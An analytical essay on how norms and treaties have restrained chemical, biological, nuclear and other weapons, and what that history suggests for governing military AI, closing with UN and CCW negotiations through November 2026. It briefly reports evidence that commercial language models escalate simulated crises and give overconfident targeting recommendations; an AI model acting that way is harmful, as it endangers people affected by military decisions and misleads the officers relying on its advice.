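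Three governments used force over attacks that had not harmed their own citizens, which is rare. But these strikes were brief and left the government in power, and Syria was a weak state with one strong protector, Russia. The penalties for Russia itself have been much milder. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces in Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and riot-control agents such as tear gas. Russia denied this and accused Ukraine in return. OPCW experts later confirmed tear gas in samples from the front line, but they had no mandate to say who had used it. Dutch and German intelligence services said in 2025 that Russian use had become widespread. Western governments imposed asset freezes and travel bans on some Russian units and officials. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in 2023.

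Russia's alleged conduct would clearly breach the convention, which forbids riot-control agents as a method of warfare but lets police use them on crowds. Even so, nobody has proposed a military response. Allison and colleagues expect the public to be fairly indifferent to this kind of breach because people are used to governments using tear gas at home. Russia's denials suggest that it still recognises the ban. They also let it avoid most of the blame while its troops, if the accusations are right, continue to benefit from whatever advantage the gas gives them.

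### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, joined it, and then greatly expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, after a defector described the programme to Western intelligence.

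The treaty had no inspectors, and Soviet participants later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In fact President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. His advisers thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet government had just as many reasons to think them unnecessary but built them anyway, so the pattern Horowitz and Narang describe has at least one very large exception. Soviet leaders hid the programme because of the norm, but apparently did not doubt that they should have one.

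Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft protocol. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and finds that almost 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification is possible mainly when rivals feel very vulnerable to each other and trust each other a little.

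### Treaties made without the major powers

Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area) are more ordinary weapons, and many armies stockpiled them. Both kill civilians long after a war because unexploded devices stay in the ground. Governments first restricted mines, without banning them, in a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that works by consensus. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* describes how that protocol, at first regarded as a failure, prepared the way for the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which governments negotiated outside the CCW.

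In 2007 a group of states led by Norway tried the same route for cluster munitions, after years of blocked talks in the CCW. Wan and colleagues identify four features of this Oslo Process that distinguished it from the older forum:

1. Governments committed themselves to a shared goal before negotiating. Those that opposed a ban could not easily join and spend years disputing whether to have one.
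2. They set a two-year deadline, so delay was no longer a way of winning.
3. They allowed voting, which removed each state's veto.
4. They included campaign groups alongside governments. Deminers and survivors could challenge military claims about how reliable the weapons were.

The result was the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Wan and colleagues count 111 states that accepted it. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, partly because the negotiating method didn't let them block the text, so they had less reason to help write it. Even so, the treaty makes some concessions to the United States. Its members may still fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions, which mattered a great deal to NATO countries.

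Supporters of such treaties argue that the stigma also affects states that haven't joined, and the American record gives them some support. The United States has laid hardly any anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and it last used cluster munitions on a large scale in Iraq in 2003. However, it suspended mine exports in 1992, five years before the mine ban treaty, and since 2003 it has fought few wars in which it needed either weapon to stop a large army. Its mine policy has also changed with the president, more than it would have if American officials had internalised the norm. Barack Obama confined American mines to Korea, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

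The war in Ukraine tested the stigma on cluster munitions more severely. Russia used them from the first days of the 2022 invasion, and Ukraine has used them too. In February 2022 the White House spokeswoman said reported Russian attacks with banned weapons could be war crimes. In July 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine because ordinary artillery ammunition was running short. Washington defended the decision at length and got Ukraine to promise not to use the shells in cities and to record where they fell. Several allies said they disagreed, but none imposed a penalty.

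By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, the long explanation is a sign that the norm existed, and the promises may have saved some lives. Wan and colleagues make the stronger claim that the treaty has done real damage to the reputations of those who use the weapons. They do not measure this damage, and whatever its extent, it did not stop either army or its suppliers. American voters seem to have judged the shipments mainly along party lines. According to Allison and colleagues, a plurality of Democrats eventually supported Biden's decision, while most Republicans opposed it.

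Then some members began to leave the treaties. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty took effect in March 2025. By the end of February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all left the Mine Ban Treaty, and Ukraine had announced it was suspending its obligations. All six countries border Russia, which never joined either treaty and has used both weapons in Ukraine. Their governments said they could not go without mines that a likely invader was free to use.

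These withdrawals are strong evidence for the security model. Finland and Poland joined the mine treaty in 2012, when an invasion looked unlikely, and left when it looked possible. But Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay, and the great majority of members are still in the treaty. The countries that left did so openly, with the required notice, and promised to use mines responsibly. Without denying that mines harm civilians, they argued that a total ban is wrong for a country in their position. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this argument is somewhere between a dispute over application and an attack on validity. Other frightened governments could make the same argument.

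### Blinding lasers

In 1995 the members of the CCW agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. This was one of the very few times governments banned a weapon before anyone had used it in war. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban, which Scharre and Lamberth consider remarkably successful so far.

Blinding laser weapons were close to deployment: an American programme for a portable laser was well advanced, and a Chinese company was already advertising one for export. Campaigners, led by the International Committee of the Red Cross, argued that permanently blinding people was cruel and served no military purpose. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, researchers cited by Project Ploughshares, point out that this case rested on the unnecessary suffering of soldiers, whereas the case against mines rested on harm to civilians. Officers could easily imagine their own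 troops being blinded, with no treatment available.

Under the ban on blinding lasers, an army may kill a soldier but may not blind him. That is odd if one thinks only of consequences, so the ban looks like a real judgement about what is decent. But governments gave up very little. The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the lasers they needed to measure distances and guide bombs, as well as "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily. They also had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier. The ban is evidence that major powers can agree early and in a forum where each has a veto, but not that they would do so for a weapon they valued.

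### When powerful states have complied

Scharre and Lamberth divide the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. A ban is desirable to governments when a weapon has modest military value and seems either horrible or likely to upset the political or military order. It is feasible when the rule is clear, armies can follow it in practice, others can see whether they do, and only a few states have to agree. They draw on the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both compared many past attempts at arms control and found that a weapon's effectiveness is perhaps the most important factor. Crootof considers public opinion "far from decisive".

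The major powers' conduct mostly fits this scheme. They accepted bans on gas and blinding lasers, for which they had substitutes, and stayed out of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, which their generals still wanted. A weapon can also become more valuable after a government has renounced it, as cluster shells did when Ukraine ran short of other ammunition. Low military value is not enough by itself to ensure restraint, since the Soviet biological programme continued for years because outsiders could not see it.

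Nuclear non-use is the main exception to the rule about military value, since nobody doubts that the weapons are effective. But it satisfies the other conditions unusually well. The line between using a nuclear weapon and not using one is clear, only nine governments have to observe it, and no army could explode one over a battlefield in secret. Retaliation could also be worse than for any other weapon.

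Scharre and Lamberth claim that in the heat of war, fear of enemy reprisal restrains militaries and international disapproval does not. The history of gas in the Second World War supports them, but the Korean War suggests that the claim is too strong. Disapproval did weigh on Eisenhower, partly because he needed allies who would have been horrified if he had used nuclear weapons. Russia has depended less on the governments that object to its conduct in Ukraine, and has found partners, such as North Korea, that do not object.

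Reciprocity also affects the weaker members of a treaty. A government that does not expect to fight a powerful neighbour can keep a ban for years even if the neighbour rejects it, as Finland did with mines from 2012. Once it expects a fight, the neighbour's refusal to join becomes an argument for leaving.

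## How does military AI differ from the weapons that norms have restrained?

Gas shells, mines and nuclear warheads are physical objects that an inspector can photograph and count. "Military AI" covers a range of systems, including drones that pick their own targets, programs that rank targets for an officer, and software that sorts signals from early-warning satellites or schedules repairs. The history of earlier weapons may be a better guide to some of these systems than to others.

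### Three lessons from nuclear history

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, draws three lessons from the control of nuclear weapons. Norms can slow the spread of a weapon once governments build them into institutions. Organised communities of experts can get arms control started. The third lesson is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise from the ordinary working of a complicated system. Assurances of "meaningful human control", the proposed standard that people must keep real and not merely formal control over the use of force, are therefore largely inadequate.

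The nuclear record partly supports the claim about institutions, and governments could set up regular review meetings for military AI like those of the NPT. But the nuclear norm had help that an AI norm would lack. Inspectors could track uranium, and the United States could offer Japan or South Korea protection in place of nuclear weapons of their own. It is hard to see what the United States could offer a country for giving up autonomous drones, which that country might want for a border war even with a nuclear ally.

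*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often mention that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do enormous harm. The differences that weaken the analogy are mostly practical. AI is software, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. No event has produced the kind of agreement about its dangers that followed Hiroshima. In one of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and colleagues add a political difference. They argue that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only once each was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons, and they find no such shared understanding about AI.

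Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Her review left out works that propose extending existing law to AI weapons, so it covers the debate on advanced AI in general better than the debate on drones and targeting software.

Whether Maas's claim about experts holds depends on who employs them. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, Eoin McNamara (2024) points out that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked on government programmes, although some prominent developers have warned the public about the technology.

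### Accidents and the person at the controls

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, had already set out the argument about accidents step by step, drawing it from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island. Perrow held that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Operators of a complex system cannot see how all its parts interact, and tight coupling means that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

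Maas thinks many AI systems have both properties. After a failure, the crew may not know whether a sensor, the training data or an enemy's trick caused it. They may not recognise a near miss, so they lose the chance to learn from it. In battle, the system also has to act quickly on messy information. Extra safety devices give it more parts that can fail. A human supervisor helps less than expected, because people get into the habit of agreeing with a machine that is usually reliable.

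During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. The operators could have refused to fire, but they trusted the system. The Stanley Center gives a similar explanation for why the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew had a confusing display and trusted the ship's fire-control system too much to question it.

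Maas makes an exception for slow decisions, where a person has time to catch an error. Officers who spend days reviewing a list of targets could therefore have real control, while a missile crew with seconds to fire could have almost none. An army that adopts AI to move faster gives up the time people need to catch errors.

*Machine Failing* (2024) disputes the idea that such accidents are inevitable. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. The software tracked missiles less precisely the longer the computer ran. Technicians knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they did not rush its release because they assumed that crews would restart the computer often enough. The article blames the way armed forces buy software. Contractors write it to a fixed specification, and soldiers try it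 only near the end of development, when changes are difficult and expensive. By one estimate from military aviation, 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety come at the concept stage.

Both accounts undermine the idea that a person's approval makes a weapon safe, but they suggest different remedies. If better procurement prevents most accidents, governments could agree on standards for design and testing and keep using the systems. If Maas is right, they would have to keep AI out of some roles altogether. The faults described in *Machine Failing* were in conventional software, where engineers could find and correct them. That is harder in a system that has learned its behaviour from data, so the article's optimistic conclusion probably applies only partly to AI.

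Accidents also threaten a norm because the other side must decide whether the breach was deliberate. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recount how Britain and Germany lost their early restraint about bombing cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler answered with the Blitz. They also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. An autonomous weapon that misidentified its target could set off similar retaliation, and the enemy would have little reason to believe the software was at fault.

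### What makes a weapon controllable

Scharre and Lamberth's two conditions, desirability and feasibility, help to separate the uses of AI that governments might give up from those they will probably keep. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value relative to its perceived horror. Feasibility depends mainly on whether there is a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, whether compliance can be checked, and how many states have to agree.

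Whether governments give up a weapon usually depends more on its military value than on how horrible it is. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, yet governments have gone much further in giving up gas because it has less military value to them.

Outright bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon under certain conditions. Before the Second World War, for example, governments let submarines sink merchant ships only after getting the crew to safety, and that rule collapsed because a submarine that surfaced to obey it was easy to attack. This is a discouraging precedent for restraining military AI, since many proposals would allow autonomy in some circumstances and forbid it in others.

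Scharre and Lamberth rate dozens of past agreements but do not rate individual uses of AI. Applying their criteria to three of those uses, alongside three older weapons, gives roughly this picture:

| Weapon or use | Military value | Perceived horror | Clarity of the line | Can others check? | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Very high | Clear | Largely, through inspections and test detection | Few have them; many could build them |
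| Chemical weapons | Modest for states with good alternatives | High | Clear: "no gas" | Partly, through inspections and samples | Many |
| Blinding lasers | Low, since temporary dazzlers remain legal | High | Fairly clear: depends on the laser's purpose | No inspections, but injuries would be noticeable | Fairly few makers |
| Autonomous anti-personnel weapons | High, especially against jamming | Disputed | Unclear: how much human control is enough? | Hardly | Many |
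| AI decision-support systems | High | Low, unless people link them to particular deaths | Very unclear | Hardly | Many |
| AI in nuclear command | Low for launch decisions, higher for warning and analysis | Very high | Clear for launch decisions, unclear for advice | Hardly | Nine |

AI in nuclear command looks the most promising of the three, even though compliance is hard to check. Only nine governments have to agree, and leaders have little wish to let a machine decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch. Governments would therefore give up very little by promising to keep launch decisions in human hands, as they did when they banned blinding lasers, so keeping the promise would be weak evidence that they would restrain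 an AI system they valued.

The harder problem is the software that informs the person who decides. War on the Rocks warns that AI in nuclear operations might rely on poor training data, reinforce its users' biases or clash with older command systems. A president could keep the promise and still order a launch because of a false warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also names the speed of AI-enabled war as a danger, though it says the effect of AI on nuclear stability may change as armed forces gain experience.

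Drones that hunt people without a pilot are harder to ban because soldiers have good reasons to want them. An enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, but a drone that finds its own target keeps going without one. People also disagree about how horrifying these drones are. Critics object to a machine choosing whom to kill, and supporters can answer that a machine does not panic or take revenge. Scharre and Lamberth expect some uses of AI to seem less dangerous because people believe, rightly or wrongly, that it has superhuman precision.

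A decision-support system looks like office software and leaves no distinctive wound. The public could come to see such systems differently if it connected them with particular deaths. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* cites preliminary evidence that commercial language models escalate simulated crises and make overconfident targeting recommendations in real operations.

A government gives up a new weapon more easily before its armed forces depend on it, although it may hesitate because nobody yet knows how useful the weapon will be. Scharre and Lamberth warned in 2022 that limits on AI might come too late if armed forces had already built it into their operations. Armed forces have largely done so with targeting software, but they have not built AI into the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

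### Why inspectors cannot see the difference

A small drone with a camera, a flight computer, a radio and an explosive charge can be remotely piloted or autonomous. In the remotely piloted version, the camera sends its picture to an operator, who marks a target. In the autonomous version, an onboard program marks the target by comparing the picture with what it has learned about how soldiers or vehicles look. In both versions, the flight computer then steers the drone towards the mark. The two drones can have identical bodies, cameras and chips, and a witness to the explosion could not tell which one had caused it.

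The owner of a piloted drone can make it autonomous by loading a new program, and can do this to thousands of drones almost as easily as to one. An inspector who has checked the software therefore cannot be sure that it is still the same a day later. Cheating on a nuclear agreement is much slower, since a government needs years to build an enrichment plant, and enrichment leaves uranium particles that inspectors can pick up with a swab.

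Inspectors could not detect a violation involving a decision-support system by checking whether a human was involved. The records would show that an officer approved the strike, whether the officer had studied the evidence for an hour or clicked after ten seconds. To enforce meaningful human control, someone would have to verify how carefully the officer had considered the evidence.

Punishment deters much less when discovery is unlikely. In the earlier example of a government tempted to build a forbidden weapon, the loss on discovery was three times the benefit, so it would build the weapon whenever the chance of discovery was below one in four. If that chance falls to one in twenty, the loss has to exceed nineteen times the benefit to deter the government, and few governments would impose a penalty that severe over a software update.

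Scharre and Lamberth consider several ways around the problem. Governments could accept intrusive inspections, with devices that report any change to a weapon's software, or they could fix the permitted program in hardware that nobody can rewrite. But inspections might reveal the weapon's weaknesses to a rival. And if an army made a harmless improvement to the software just before a war, the resulting report might convince its enemies that it was cheating.

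Governments could also limit something that outsiders can see. If they feared swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, including piloted ones. Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missiles because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. A ban on small armed drones would be very hard to get now that Russia and Ukraine both rely on piloted ones.

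Governments could also regulate outward behaviour, such as how closely an uncrewed ship may approach other vessels. Sailors can observe this behaviour, although a software update could change it. Nobody can observe a rival's nuclear command system in the same way.

The remaining option is to control computer chips, which are physical objects. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks this could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, if governments develop the methods and institutions in time.

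### Cheap chips and civilian models

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the equipment needed to produce those chips. This makes chips the nearest equivalent to uranium. But running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, and the model is a file that its owner can publish or a thief can copy. Lamberth and Scharre note that open-source equivalents of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and DALL·E, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. The computing power needed for training also falls over time. From 2012 to 2021, the amount needed to reach a given standard in image recognition halved every nine months, falling to about one four-thousandth of the original amount.

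Many AI weapons don't need a large model. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly fourteen times less powerful than an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. The paper also describes a dataset of Chinese origin for training a program to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Controls on advanced chips might restrict the largest models, but they would not restrict systems like these.

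*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) stresses that armed forces can also use models that companies first developed for civilians. A program that finds people in aerial video can help a rescue team or guide a weapon. The NPT requires non-nuclear states to account for their uranium even when it is for a power station, but no government could account for every copy of an image-recognition program. Developers can try to restrict how customers use their models. The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic over the safety limits on its model Claude shows that a government may resist, and cep expects similar tensions elsewhere.

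Because AI has so many uses, campaigners have no single object to condemn. Opponents of gas or land mines could show people the weapon and the injuries it caused. Scharre and Lamberth argue that a pledge of "no AI" would be about as practical as a promise by nineteenth-century governments to fight without industry. People also disagree about what counts as AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level ability across most mental tasks, would make the problem worse, because one system could draft letters, plan supplies and choose targets. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to such systems, and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

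The comparison with industry is also hopeful, because governments banned some industrial products, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, without trying to ban chemistry. A norm on AI would likewise have to condemn a particular act, such as letting a machine decide to kill a person. The ban on blinding lasers is a useful model because it depends on what a laser is designed to do and sets no limit on its power, so new technology does not easily make it obsolete. But target-recognition software has many legitimate uses, whereas a manufacturer would struggle to give an innocent explanation for a laser designed to blind people.

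### Rules about conduct

Péczeli (2024) argues in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that governments can restrain dangerous uses of these technologies without trying to stop their development. A ban on possession requires inspectors because a rival could hide the weapon for years, whereas breaking a rule about conduct requires an act that the victim may notice. Péczeli suggests, for example, that nuclear powers promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces and command systems. They could not easily verify compliance, but the threat of a response in kind might encourage them to keep the promise.

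Such political commitments are quick to negotiate, need no ratification and can change with the technology. They may also create expectations that gradually make some practices unacceptable. Péczeli concedes that the lack of verification makes breaches harder to detect, and that the lack of a legal obligation makes it harder to rally other governments to punish them. A government can also easily abandon such a commitment when its circumstances change.

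Some older rules about conduct have lasted without inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth judge that the 1899 ban on expanding bullets succeeded in limiting their use in battle, and that the 1925 Geneva Protocol largely succeeded in the Second World War. But in both cases the other side could recognise a breach, because gas affects everyone nearby and a surgeon can identify an unusual wound. Outsiders cannot see whether a human or a program chose a target. Because they can more easily see what the weapon hit, a rule against attacking certain places or people would be easier to enforce than one requiring a human to choose the target. A rule about what may be attacked would not satisfy those who object to a machine making that choice.

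Scharre and Lamberth say that mutual restraint depends on either fear of the enemy's response or "internal norms of appropriateness". Fear works poorly when the enemy cannot detect a breach. An officer's belief that a machine should not choose whom to kill can restrain without that detection, because officers know what their own units are doing. A norm that people sincerely accepted could therefore matter more for AI than for weapons that satellites can count. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had accepted it, and a government that quietly stopped following it might face no reaction.

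### The record of 128 agreements

Arms control without inspectors is common. Wan and colleagues sort their 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. The strictest gives an independent body, such as the IAEA, access to confirm what governments report. The next requires governments to report on themselves, but nobody checks the reports. The third only lets members raise concerns with one another. The largest group, almost 40 per cent of the agreements, has no oversight.

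The strictest kind of agreement peaked in the 1990s, when governments made 17. They made none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues fear that an AI treaty would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, with voluntary reports that nobody verifies.

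Wan and colleagues' figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026 and do not measure whether governments obeyed the agreements. A minor protocol counts as much as the NPT. Agreements without inspectors include both the fairly successful ban on expanding bullets and the submarine rules that collapsed in war, so we cannot tell from the 40 per cent figure how well such agreements work. Some of the classification also looks doubtful. Wan and colleagues place the American and Soviet SALT agreements of the 1970s in the main era of independent inspection, although the two governments monitored each other with their own satellites. The lack of new verified treaties after the 1990s may partly reflect earlier success, since chemical weapons, for example, already had an inspectorate and did not need another.

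Wan and colleagues nevertheless hope that there will soon be an opportunity to restrain military AI, when its risks are visible but armies do not yet depend on autonomous systems. American, Russian and Chinese leaders may well come to feel vulnerable to one another's AI, but verification also requires a little trust, and the end of New START suggests that even a little is now hard to find.

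## What have states agreed about military AI, and who has refused?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI, but the general laws of war apply to it. An army that uses targeting software must still distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Governments have argued since 2014 about whether they need anything more. They have produced a set of principles and several voluntary declarations and UN resolutions. In November 2026 they failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons.

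### Talks in Geneva, 2014 to September 2026

Most of the argument has taken place in the CCW, the consensus-based convention under which governments banned blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

In November 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles. They agreed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans stay responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". They also agreed to check the legality of new weapons and to guard against hacking and theft. But the principles do not ban any weapon or require a human to control each attack. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, a campaign account of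 the expert talks, Russia and the United States objected to treating human control as a critical issue.

The principles belong to the first stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle, when a norm is still emerging. The United States, Russia and China all accepted them, which is rare in this field. But the principles mostly restate law that the three governments had accepted long before, so their agreement is little evidence that any of them would give up a weapon.

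The experts' instructions became more ambitious over the next few years. In 2021 the members told them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). The 2023 instructions were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary text, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same draft. The Dutch disarmament ambassador called the 2023 wording "a carefully crafted formula" (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

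Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired that work and divided the draft into sections that governments could revise separately (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Governments accepted this description only provisionally, because nothing was final until they had agreed on everything. Still, having any common description was an achievement, since they had spent years disputing what the talks were about.

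In September 2025, 42 governments said that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such governments, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in the UN transcript of a preparatory meeting. On the same day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted the talks would lead to international rules. The United States and Russia had accepted a list of elements but had not agreed that it should become law.

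### Voluntary declarations

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it published a revised version that November. Governments that endorse the declaration agree to review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train operators, test systems throughout their service lives, and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly sixty states had joined by the end of 2024, most of them American allies or partners, but Russia and China had not.

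The declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons, so it is broader than the CCW talks. It is also much easier to accept. A competent general would want most of its measures anyway, because a weapon that fails unpredictably endangers its own side. The measures are procedural norms, or standards for doing a job properly, and they leave a government free to build any weapon it likes. The declaration has no inspectors or penalties, so outsiders can't easily tell which endorsers have changed their practice.

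The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. At The Hague in February 2023, about sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. The hosts did not invite Russia, and Israel attended but did not sign. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, since each wanted responsible limits but feared accepting them while its rivals did not.

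Endorsements fell by more than 40 per cent between the second and third summits, when they should have grown if this norm were cascading. Some governments may have joined later or stayed away from a text they considered too specific, so the figures don't show that 26 governments changed their minds about responsible AI. Donald Trump had also returned to office in January 2025, and some allies may not have wanted to sign a text that the United States would not. But the United States had been a leading promoter of voluntary commitments, so its refusal to endorse even a non-binding text was a serious loss.

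### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but they are not binding. Austria introduced the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, which includes every UN member.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Governments against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
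| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support has hardly changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the resolution of 29 October 2026 called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Over the same period, the United States switched its vote from yes to no.

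A state can vote for "an instrument" without committing to a binding treaty. During the November conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding text, and Jurist describes even this group as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. So roughly sixty of the governments that voted for negotiations in October had not declared support for a treaty. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote no in October, but three weeks later diplomats named all four among the countries resisting binding rules.

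The norm long ago passed Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of one-third of states, if support is measured by votes. But it has not reached a tipping point because too few critical states support it, and the holdouts include most of the governments with the largest programmes.

In December 2024 the Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, by 159 votes to 2. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The resolution deals mainly with exchanging views, so states can discuss targeting software and other systems that the CCW talks leave out, but it sets few rules for them.

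### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate expired in 2026, and the CCW's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (a binding treaty attached to the convention) within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 negotiating days a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period.

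In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a treaty by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August, warning that "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" would cross a moral line (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026). In a video message to the conference, Guterres asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

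Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers, which are the campaign groups, international bodies and non-member states that attend without a vote. At the 2024 annual meeting, Russia had similarly refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other members restricted observers (Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). As in 2024, delegates responded to the objection by meeting informally, but this excluded the European Union, among others. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-members.

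Early in the week, a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed in the closed meeting.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" | Every operative part was in dispute |
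| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No promise of a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No mention of binding force |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate" an instrument | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" both gone |

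According to Jurist, the final document that negotiators agreed on gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should bind them.

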